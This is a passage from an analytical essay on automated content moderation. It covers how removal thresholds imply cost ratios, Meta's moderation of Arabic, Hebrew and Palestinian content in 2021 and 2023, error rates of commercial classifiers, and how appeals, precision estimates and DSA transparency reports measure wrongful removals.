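If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, it should be 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. The totals for the invented platform confirm this:

| Threshold | Total cost if a wrongful removal costs 4 and a miss 1 | Total cost if a wrongful removal costs 1 and a miss 3 |
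|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8,500 | 22,200 |
| 0.6 | 9,500 | 18,600 |
| 0.4 | 14,000 | 15,600 |
| 0.25 | 26,000 | 14,200 |
| 0.1 | 52,000 | 17,400 |

The rule also works in reverse. Anyone who knows a platform's threshold t can calculate the cost ratio it implies, C_FP ÷ C_FN = t ÷ (1 − t), provided the scores are calibrated:

| Threshold | How bad a wrongful removal is compared with a miss |
|---|---|
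| 0.95 | 19 times as bad |
| 0.8 | 4 times as bad |
| 0.5 | Equally bad |
| 0.4 | Two thirds as bad |
| 0.25 | One third as bad |

Meta reportedly required 95% certainty before banning advertisers for fraud. By this reasoning, it considered banning one honest advertiser as bad as letting 19 fraudsters stay, though its managers may never have thought of it that way. Engineers can choose a threshold because it produces a manageable number of appeals or meets a precision target. The invented platform's threshold of 0.8 implies that it considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss. Its 90% precision is easy to misread as implying a ratio of nine.

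The choice of threshold also depends on whose harms the company counts. A missed threat mainly hurts the person threatened, and a wrongful removal mainly hurts the author and the people who wanted to read the post. Either error hurts the company only if users leave, advertisers complain or newspapers report it. Douek points out that platforms are businesses with a stake in how the two errors are balanced, so the threshold that is best for the company could be quite wrong for its users.

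### Demotion, human review and popular posts

Platforms can do more than remove a post or leave it alone. The cost rule supports Rosen's argument that Facebook should demote or review a post when it is not sure enough to remove the post.

Keep the cost of a wrongful removal at 4 and the cost of a miss at 1. Suppose demoting a violating post prevents half its harm, and demoting a harmless one costs 1, a quarter as much as removing it. The expected costs are then:

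- p for leaving the post alone
- 0.5p + (1 − p) for demoting it
- 4 × (1 − p) for removing it

Leaving the post alone has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.67, demotion does from there to about 0.86, and removal does above that. Without demotion, the platform should remove every post with p above 0.8. A platform that gains a milder option should therefore remove somewhat fewer posts, and the resulting drop in removals would not mean that it had become careless.

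Human reviewers can reduce missed violations without a matching rise in wrongful removals, but there are never enough of them to check every post. They are most useful on posts scored near the threshold, since they would rarely change the outcome for posts scored 0.01 or 0.99. Suppose the invented platform's reviewers can check 2,000 posts and don't make mistakes. If they check the ones scored between 0.6 and 0.8, they remove 1,400 violating posts and leave the 600 harmless ones up. Recall rises from 27% to 41%, and wrongful removals stay at 300.

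In March 2020, platforms lost much of this capacity when they sent their moderators home because of the pandemic. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube warned that they would rely more on software and make more mistakes. As Douek notes, they could instead have cut back their use of software too and accepted more missed violations. The choice was fairly easy, because the platforms would then have filled with spam and dangerous medical advice.

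A platform can also account for how many people will probably see a post. If a violating post is likely to reach ten times the usual audience, missing it might count as 10 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.29. But wrongly removing a popular post also deprives more people of something they wanted to see, and if both errors count ten times as much, the threshold stays at 0.8. A lower threshold for popular posts therefore makes sense for something like a viral scam, but is harder to justify for war footage, which may have a large audience because it is important.

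The loosest matching isn't always the best setting, even for material that almost everyone wants removed. Douek describes how Cloudflare, an internet company, gave its customers a free tool for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. Strict matching would miss altered copies, while loose matching would produce false alarms that took up the time of people investigating real cases. Cloudflare let each customer choose the setting, reasoning that a news site and a file-sharing service have different needs.

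All these calculations rely on calibrated scores, and a classifier can be well calibrated in one language and badly calibrated in another. Suppose a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation in English but only a 50% chance in a dialect for which the company had little training data. If the company uses a removal threshold of 0.8 for both, it unintentionally accepts a 50% risk of wrongful removal for a dialect post at the threshold, compared with 20% for an English post.

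### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Something similar probably happened to Palestinian users of Facebook and Instagram in May 2021, when a dispute over evictions in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an outside inquiry into whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, which interviewed staff and affected users, examined internal data and published its conclusions in September 2022.

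BSR found both errors in both languages, but Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic and left up more violating content in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the violence. On peak days, cases rose to as much as ten times the normal level, and Meta didn't have enough reviewers in either language.

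No single threshold could have fixed this. Meta had no Hebrew classifier, so there were no scores to apply a threshold to, and the Arabic scores were suspect. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than others. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. The classifiers were trained on reviewers' decisions, so they would have learned to repeat the reviewers' misunderstandings.

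Some of the errors did not involve scores. An employee at one of Meta's contractors copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a block list. Instagram and Facebook users mostly used the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, and Meta hid the hashtag from search results during clashes there.

The higher rate of wrongful removals per user in Arabic doesn't prove that the classifier was less accurate in that language. Suppose two groups each publish 10,000 posts, and a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 1,000 posts from the first group and 100 from the second. All other posts score zero. At a threshold of 0.8, the platform removes 100 harmless posts from the first group and 10 from the second, although its precision is 90% in both. BSR had no data on how often people broke the rules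 in each language, but it thought Palestinians were more likely to violate Meta's ban on praising terrorist organisations, because Hamas governed Gaza and the policy made no exception for praise of its work in government. The evidence about dialects and reviewers still suggests a real difference in accuracy, but the size of that difference is unknown.

Wrongful removals also do more harm than usual in these weeks. Each one could add a strike to the user's account, and strikes made later posts harder to find. Users who didn't appeal kept the strikes. Losing reach in the middle of a conflict harms a journalist or an activist much more than losing one holiday photo would. Missed incitement is also more dangerous at such times. Since both kinds of error do more harm, a crisis doesn't automatically justify a lower threshold.

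A global average can hide problems like these completely. Here are the invented platform's 3,000 removals again, with two smaller languages shown separately:

| | Violating posts | Removed | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 500 | 400 | 150 | 250 | 63% | 50% |
| Language B | 500 | 20 | 1 | 481 | 95% | 4% |
| All other languages | 9,000 | 2,580 | 149 | 6,569 | 94% | 27% |
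| Whole platform | 10,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 7,300 | 90% | 27% |

Posts in language A account for half of all wrongful removals but only 5% of violations. In language B, the platform removes almost nothing. The bottom row shows neither problem. Combining the results for only A and B hides them too, because A's high recall offsets B's low recall, giving a combined recall of 27%.

BSR made 21 recommendations, including better routing of Arabic posts by dialect, a working Hebrew classifier, and a team to measure both kinds of error during a crisis. According to the legal site Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out ten of them and parts of four more. It was still assessing six and declined to fund research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media.

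### Lower thresholds in October 2023

Thirteen months after BSR's review, Meta deliberately changed its thresholds in the same region. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram and managers made the automatic filters stricter, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) in the *Wall Street Journal*. When the comments continued, especially from the Palestinian territories, Meta made the filters stricter again, but only in those territories.

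According to the *Journal*'s figures, reported in Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta had been acting on comments when its software was 80% certain they were offensive. It lowered this threshold to 40% in parts of the Middle East and then to 25% for Palestinians. A spokesperson said this was because more of the comments from Palestinians broke the company's rules.

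If the scores were calibrated, Meta had treated a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed one, then lowered that to two thirds as bad, and to one third as bad for comments by Palestinians. On the invented platform, these two changes would raise the number of mistakes from 300 to 2,400 and then to 5,800. A lower threshold is reasonable for hiding a comment than for deleting a post, because hiding is less drastic. But that doesn't explain the change, since the filter was already hiding comments before the attack, at a threshold of 80%.

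Meta's explanation could in principle justify the change even if Meta weighed wrongful removals against missed violations as it had before. If violations had become much more common, a comment scored 0.4 after the attack might have been as likely to break the rules as one scored 0.8 before it. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is violating, 0.4 means 2 to 3, and 0.25 means 1 to 3. If violating and harmless comments otherwise looked the same as before, the odds that a randomly chosen comment broke the rules would need to have risen sixfold to justify the 40% threshold and twelvefold to justify 25%. Increases that large are possible in the days after a massacre, but they are less likely to last for weeks, so a threshold based on them would need regular review.

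Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell reported that Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic, as BSR had suspected a year earlier. This is another reason to doubt the 25% threshold, because it was Meta's lowest and applied where the software's confidence scores were probably least reliable.

The separate thresholds also meant that Meta could hide a comment scored 0.3 if it came from Ramallah and leave up one with the same score from Haifa. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and Muslim employees objected on an internal forum. Meta could reply that equal treatment should mean equal protection for readers, which may require different thresholds if one area produces more abuse. That argument would be stronger if Meta had measured how many harmless comments it was hiding in each place and found the shares similar.

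Meta lowered its thresholds for posts as well as comments. By its own account in the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023, Meta reduced the certainty its software needed to remove graphic violence from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, knowing that it would miss fewer violations but make more wrongful removals. An Oversight Board summary says Meta did the same for hate speech, incitement and bullying. By 11 December, more than two months after the attack, Meta still hadn't restored the old thresholds.

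The decision concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. Software removed it for graphic violence. Meta restored it behind a warning screen once the Oversight Board took up the case, and the Board agreed. In a companion case, Meta had also removed and later restored a video of a woman begging her Hamas kidnappers not to kill her.

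The hospital video might have been removed even under the old, higher threshold. When the user appealed, software automatically rejected the appeal because classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post was violating. A higher threshold doesn't protect posts that classifiers wrongly flag with high confidence. The people who posted them need an appeal to a person or system that won't necessarily repeat the mistake.

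The Board accepted that a company can temporarily put safety first in an emergency, but not that it should err on the side of removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes. It also gave Meta some credit for reducing the harm of each mistake by no longer giving users strikes when it automatically removed copies of known videos. Under the cost rule, this change lowers C_FP and makes a lower threshold easier to defend, though the Board thought it was not enough.

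It is unclear how many wrongful removals followed. Human Rights Watch (2023) examined 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship from over 60 countries and found them consistent with years of complaints about Meta's treatment of pro-Palestinian content, but acknowledged that the cases might not be representative. They show that such removals happened at least hundreds of times, but locating Meta on the trade-off curve would also require the numbers of correct removals and missed violations.

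### Errors in commercial classifiers

Outsiders can test the moderation classifiers that some companies sell, though they can't test Meta's. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, the Google-owned service that researchers had used to study hate speech on X. They ran the tests between March and August 2024, so the results apply to an older generation of models.

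The tests used four existing datasets of texts labelled as hateful or not. Two of them show the pattern well. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments in which the hatred is usually explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and insinuation.

| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implicit: harmless texts flagged | Implicit: hateful texts missed |
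|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more implicit hatred than explicit hatred. Implicit hatred often contains no slur and may not name the group it attacks. Google missed very little explicit hatred, but it flagged more than half of the harmless comments.

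About half the texts in these collections are hateful, so even the best results would look much worse on a real platform, where hateful posts are rarer. At Amazon's error rates for explicit hatred, the invented platform would get about 9,200 correct flags and 74,000 wrong ones, a precision of 11%. A platform could still use the service at that setting to choose posts for human review, but not to delete them automatically.

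Hartmann and colleagues also calculated the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 50%. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it helps show whether errors come from a bad threshold or a bad classifier. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hatred, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, yet its AUC was 82.9%. It ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Google's AUC on a collection of short, explicit posts was 52.2%, so close to chance that no threshold would make the classifier work well on them. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that poorly chosen thresholds probably cause some of the errors and asked the vendors to give customers better guidance.

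The errors varied by the group a text was about. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services tended to flag harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people too often and to miss implicit hatred against disabled people. Microsoft's was especially likely to miss hatred aimed at Asian and Latino people.

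To find out why, the researchers wrote pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned and compared the scores. They also measured how much each word contributed to a score. The services often relied on the group's name, such as the word "black". This helps explain both errors, because a classifier that associates a group's name with abuse will flag people who use the name to describe their own lives or answer a racist, and will miss a racist who avoids it.

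These tests grouped texts by whom they were about, not by who wrote them. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work on dialect by the computer scientist Maarten Sap and others, who found that typical features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than those of white American English. If a classifier reacts to both what Black users write about and how they write, the two problems add up.

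Newer language models are better at interpreting context, but they still need a threshold or a prompt that serves as one. Switching models can change how many violations a platform catches, as it did at Pinterest.

### Choosing errors and respecting rights

Douek argues that platforms should choose their errors openly. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on over 105 million items, excluding spam and fake accounts, which is about 1.1 million a day. Even if 99% of those decisions were right, it would have made about 11,000 mistakes a day. Critics can therefore always find a scandalous example of either error. When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in 2020, its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some scammers' advertisements got through. Douek thinks it is more useful to ask how many volunteers Facebook should have been willing to block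 to stop most of the scammers.

Douek draws on the communication scholar Mike Ananny, whose *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* (2019) treats probability as one of the principles by which platforms govern speech. Courts also choose which errors to risk, since the burden of proof determines which kind of mistake is more likely at trial. American free speech law deliberately allows some harmful speech to avoid suppressing legitimate speech. Douek also cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that a procedure designed to allow for some mistakes often produces fewer of them than one that in theory produces none.

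Many people find this hard to accept when rights are at stake. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that weighing a right against other interests denies that it is a right at all. On this view, a platform wrongs a woman when it removes her post describing racist abuse, and catching ten threats with the same threshold doesn't excuse it. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia objected on more practical grounds, comparing balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The cost rule seems to require that kind of judgement, because it puts the harm to a silenced user and the harm to a threatened one on the same scale.

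Douek replies that platforms already weigh these interests, and that refusing to discuss the weighing only hides how they do it. Balancing does not have to mean weak protection for speech, since a platform can give free expression much more weight than the reasons for restricting it. It can also look for the mildest measure that works, such as a label or a demotion. She concedes that private companies have no mandate or special competence to make these judgements, but thinks governments could not make most of them either, because there are too many decisions and official censorship is a danger.

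Her reply to Scalia is persuasive within limits. A platform that automates removal has to set a threshold, and any threshold implies a judgment about how many missed violations are as bad as one wrongful removal, whether or not anyone can justify it. Dworkin's objection is harder to dismiss, because a platform that only minimises total harm may let the mistakes fall mainly on one group, as in language A. But respecting rights doesn't require perfect accuracy, which no court achieves. A platform could set a maximum rate of wrongful removals for every language, guarantee an appeal that doesn't depend on the original classifier, and then choose the threshold that misses the fewest violations within those limits. It would probably miss more violations overall than if it only minimised total harm, but a few people would not bear most of the mistakes made to protect everyone else.

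Douek is aware that companies could use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In August 2020, Facebook failed to take down a militia's page that urged people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". Journalists then learned that users had made 455 reports about an event the page created, 66% of all event reports that day. Failing to act on so many reports was a fault in the system, and the trade-off between wrongful removals and missed violations didn't make it unavoidable.

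For some products there may be no acceptable threshold. Douek's example is live video, where a platform has only moments to recognise a murder and software isn't good at it. She suggests that if a company can't stop violent broadcasts without also cutting off many harmless ones, it may have to reconsider whether everyone should be able to broadcast live.

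## Measuring wrongful removals: precision, appeals and error rates

A platform's choice of threshold reflects which kind of mistake it would rather make, but doesn't show how many mistakes it makes. Meta has published a direct estimate of its wrongful removals since December 2025. Before then, outsiders had to infer them from appeals, which are an unreliable measure.

### How Meta checks its own removals

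Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a simple procedure. Meta draws a sample of the items it acted on, has people label each one again, and reports the share that really broke the rules, with a 95% range. (A worked example on the page has this backwards. At 98% to 99% precision, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items are supposedly "incorrectly identified as violating".)

Precision takes far fewer labels to estimate than prevalence, because mistakes are fairly common among removals while violations are rare among views. If about 90% of removals are correct, estimating precision to within one percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01², or about 3,460 labels, compared with about 192,000 for a prevalence of 0.05%. Estimating precision separately for each of the European Union's 24 official languages would therefore take about 83,000 labels. Meta publishes one figure for Facebook and one for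 Instagram. It says that it samples in multiple languages and is confident that the global estimate is representative, but a representative average can't show whether wrongful removals affect Arabic speakers more than English speakers.

Meta measures precision separately for different policies because it needs those figures to count wrongful removals. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company removes hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so applying the precision of one to the other would be wrong. Meta multiplies each policy's removals by that policy's error rate and adds up the results. When it has too few samples, it uses the precision of the next broader group.

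The same reasoning is an argument against publishing only the overall figure. Suppose a platform removes 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 8 million posts for incitement with 50% precision. Its overall precision is 93.8%, even though half of its incitement removals were mistakes.

Precision also gives every item equal weight, so a deleted comment that two people would have read counts as much as a journalist's deleted video from a war. And Meta's estimate covers only "the majority" of its enforcement actions. If that majority were 60% of actions, with 90% precision, and the other 40% had 70% precision, overall precision would be 82%.

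Meta also judges its removals against its own rules, so a removal under an unreasonable rule counts as correct. BSR found, for instance, that Meta's ban on praising Hamas made no exception for its work in government, so removing a post that praised a Hamas-run clinic could have raised measured precision. The labellers also follow the same guidelines as the original reviewers, and their sample contains only content that Meta has already acted on. If they repeated half of the original mistakes, a true precision of 90% would be measured as 95%. Outside experts could test this by relabelling a few thousand items.

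### One in ten removals, or one in a thousand posts

Meta's two error rates for the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten removals and fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content, are related by

wrongful share of all posts = share of posts removed × (1 − precision)

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day in total. With precision of about 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, Meta must have removed roughly 490 million items. Meta put all the content produced in the quarter at "hundreds of billions" of pieces. The table uses 200 billion, the lowest figure that fits, and shows what would have happened if Meta had removed the same number of posts less carefully.

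| Precision | Wrongful removals | Share of removals | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% (about the actual figure) | 53 million | 11% | 0.03% |
| 75% | 123 million | 25% | 0.06% |
| 60% | 196 million | 40% | 0.098% |
| 0% | 490 million | 100% | 0.25% |

Meta could have said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content even if four in ten removals had been mistakes. As on the hypothetical platform, this share is small because Meta removes less than 1% of all posts.

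The smaller number is useful for estimating how likely a user's next post is to be removed by mistake, but the risk adds up over many posts. If mistakes were random, someone who published 1,000 posts and comments in a year would have about a 23% chance of losing at least one wrongly. Mistakes aren't random, however, because people who write about wars or reply to racists are much more likely to use words that classifiers associate with violations.

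Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta didn't say how long the bug lasted or which service it affected. If Facebook's earlier rate of about 400,000 wrongful removals a day had doubled for three days, there would have been 1.2 million more mistakes, but the quarter's precision would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points.

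### What appeals can and can't measure

Most platforms publish how many users appealed and how many posts were restored. The *overturn rate* is usually the share of appeals that succeed. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union from January to June 2025, is detailed enough to show how hard this rate is to interpret. The percentages here are approximate because some appeals and restorations concern removals from earlier periods.

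| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of removals restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 13.7% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23.0% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21.4% | 12% | 2.5% |
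| All organic content | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals for cybersecurity as for hateful conduct, even though appeals against cybersecurity removals were eight times as likely to succeed. The shares matched because few people appealed cybersecurity removals and nearly all who did won, while many more appealed hateful conduct removals and usually lost. Neither the appeal success rate nor the share restored gives the true error rate, because nobody rechecked the removals that users didn't appeal.

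If Meta's worldwide error rate of about one in ten also applied in Europe in those months, appeals would have corrected only about a third of the mistakes.

The invented platform has removed 3,000 posts, 300 of them wrongly. Suppose that 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 5% of the rule-breakers, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The other rows differ in how appeals work, how many mistakes the platform makes, or both.

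| Situation | True error rate | Appeals by wronged users | Appeals by rule-breakers | Posts restored | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60 | 135 | 60 | 31% |
| Users must fill in a long form | 10% | 30 | 27 | 30 | 53% |
| Users can appeal with one tap | 10% | 150 | 810 | 150 | 16% |
| Software rejects nine in ten valid appeals | 10% | 60 | 135 | 6 | 3% |
| Mistakes double and users can appeal with one tap | 20% | 300 | 720 | 300 | 29% |

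In the first four rows, the platform makes the same 300 mistakes, but the overturn rate ranges from 3% to 53%. In the last row, it makes twice as many mistakes, yet the overturn rate is slightly lower than in the first row. The fourth row is the most misleading because the platform looks accurate when it has only become worse at correcting its errors on appeal.

Appeal figures also depend on which appeals a platform offers and counts. When the pandemic reduced its review capacity in early 2020, Meta couldn't always offer an appeal, so it let users state that they disagreed with a decision. According to Meta's list of corrections, it left those statements out of its appeal figures until the first quarter of 2022. By then it was reviewing many of them, and from the second quarter it counted every case that it submitted for another review. It still leaves out disagreements that it doesn't review,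 as with many spam removals. The fall in appeals in 2020 and any rise in mid-2022 are therefore not evidence that users' satisfaction with Meta's decisions changed.

Appeal figures can still be informative when removals, appeals and restorations change at different rates. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines late 2024, when Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy concludes that wrongful removals probably increased, though he can't tell by how much. Facebook's outside advisers had warned in 2019 that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Davy also criticizes Meta for publishing no estimate of precision, but Meta published one in December 2025.

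People can also appeal when a platform leaves up something they reported, which provides a little evidence about missed violations. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and removed 190,252 posts as a result, just under 10%. People who appealed a decision against their own post were over three times as likely to win. This may be because people who report posts are often wrong about the rules, or because a second review of a post that Facebook left up tends to reach the same decision as the first.

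In the EU, users who lose an appeal can take the dispute to an independent body. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Only the most determined users get that far, so the 52% is not an overall error rate. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* puts the total number of overturned decisions at nearly 50 million in the act's first two years. The European Commission could use this figure to show that the act is not a tool of censorship, but calculating how often platforms are wrong would also require the number of decisions they made.

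### Banned accounts

Meta's estimates of precision and wrongful removals cover only content, so they don't measure wrongful account bans. A wrongful ban is a much more serious mistake than wrongly removing a post, because the user can lose years of photos, their contacts and sometimes their income.

Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. It received 3.8 million complaints and restored 861,537 accounts, about 4,800 a day. That is 23% of the complaints and 0.8% of the terminations. The 0.8% is a poor measure of the risk to real users. Facebook has roughly 260 million monthly users in the EU, so most of the terminated accounts must have been fakes, and operators of fake accounts seldom complain. The risk to a real person depends on how many genuine accounts Facebook bans, which it doesn't report.

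Under the decision rule from the previous section, a platform that considers banning an honest user 99 times as bad as leaving an abusive account online should ban only when it is 99% certain the account is abusive. For child sexual exploitation, few people would accept such a ratio, because an abuser who stays can do severe harm. With a lower ratio, the platform bans on less certainty and has to tolerate more wrongful bans, so a working appeal becomes the main protection for users banned by mistake.

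The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Board's first decision on a permanent ban, and more than 750 people submitted comments that met its terms. Many said that Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others said that they had lost accounts after being hacked, that they couldn't appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeal within moments. Some opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, and still got no useful help. Some then lost the new account too, because Meta forbids banned users from opening another.

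The commenters chose to write in, and the Board didn't investigate each story, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are. But they are consistent with the complaints that Board members had received since 2020 but had no authority to take up as cases.

In the case itself, the Board upheld the ban. An Instagram user with over 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on these death threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and even then it missed them at the first review. If the commenters are right, the same enforcement system also banned innocent people and rejected their appeals within moments.

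The Board found a large gap in Meta's penalties. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend users who break the rules. It can stop them from broadcasting live, but the next step is a permanent ban. Many users never broadcast live, and only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can. Meta's own pages are also inconsistent about whether a 30-day restriction on creating content comes after five strikes or ten. The Board wanted more intermediate penalties and said an appeal isn't effective if it sends the same information through the same automated process.

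The Board also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule, broken down by region and language, and to separate bans for a single severe violation from those for repeated violations. Meta says it has completed an earlier Board recommendation to report account restrictions. In the EU, users can challenge a ban through a dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts cases about accounts suspended in the previous six months.

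### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act is the main reason other platforms publish error rates. Article 15 requires them to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and Article 42 requires very large platforms to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Neither article prescribes a method for deciding what counts as an error.

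In its report for the first half of 2025, Meta used an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically actioned items that it later restored. Meta called the rate "directionally approximate" and acknowledged that not all restorations are errors and not all errors lead to a restoration. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so it was higher than the combined rate in all 24 languages. The most likely explanation is that the combined figure includes the vast number of accounts that Facebook terminated automatically, very few of which it restored.

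Facebook restored 23.1% of automated removals in Italian and 10.7% in English. Its software may make more mistakes in Italian, or Italian users may appeal more often.

Davy thinks the accuracy figures that platforms have published under Article 15 are "essentially meaningless". He traces the weakness of the reporting rules to a 2020 consultation in which the European Commission asked companies what they already reported. The final list of required metrics closely resembled the companies' answers. Because the law itself lists the metrics, the EU can't easily replace them.

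The European Commission standardised the format of transparency reports under the DSA in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which requires machine-readable files on a common template. The first reports to use the template covered the second half of 2025 and were due in February 2026. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the Commission promised that platforms would be easier to compare.

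### Comparing eight platforms

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the new reports from eight large platforms, which for the first time had to give accuracy, precision and recall for their automated systems. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. It is nearly useless when violations are rare. The invented platform has an accuracy of 99.2%, but it would still have 99% if it removed nothing.

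The three figures together do reveal something the reports don't state, which is what kind of material each company tested. Call accuracy a, precision c and recall r, and let b be the share of tested items that broke the rules. Missed violations are then b × (1 − r) of the items, and wrongful removals are b × r × (1 − c) ÷ c. Together they make up all the errors, 1 − a, so

b = (1 − a) ÷ ((1 − r) + r × (1 − c) ÷ c)

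The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
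| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The companies can't have been measuring the same thing. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's figures for user content are consistent with testing on roughly everything people post, while those of Pinterest, TikTok and X are consistent with testing on material that mostly broke the rules, such as posts that software had already flagged. The same classifier will have much higher precision on such material, so X's 99.8% isn't evidence that X makes fewer mistakes than YouTube. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of decisions. They may be averages over countries, and averaging could distort the implied shares for other platforms too.

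TikTok's recall figure is especially doubtful. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content TikTok acted on in the same period, without prior human review. TikTok's recall figure is identical, which suggests that it reported this share as its recall. If so, the figure leaves out every violation TikTok missed. The formula also suggests that almost everything in the test was violating, which supports this explanation.

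TikTok's reported accuracy also fell, from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) to 91.8% in the second half, under the new template. A change of definition is a much more likely cause than a sudden loss of quality. Its precision of 97.6% means that 2.4% of automated decisions were wrong. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated twice that share, 4.8%, or 8.4 million of the 175.3 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The two figures cover different regions and content, so they don't strictly conflict, though one would expect fewer reinstatements than mistakes.

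YouTube's recall of 0.15% may only mean that its software rarely removes a video by itself and leaves most decisions to people. The figure would be disastrous if it meant that violations stayed up.

Facebook's 96% for the EU is higher than the worldwide precision of a little over 90% that Meta published for the third quarter of 2025. The EU figure covers automated decisions, while the worldwide one also includes human decisions and covers many more languages. Either difference could account for the gap, and Meta can truthfully quote either figure.

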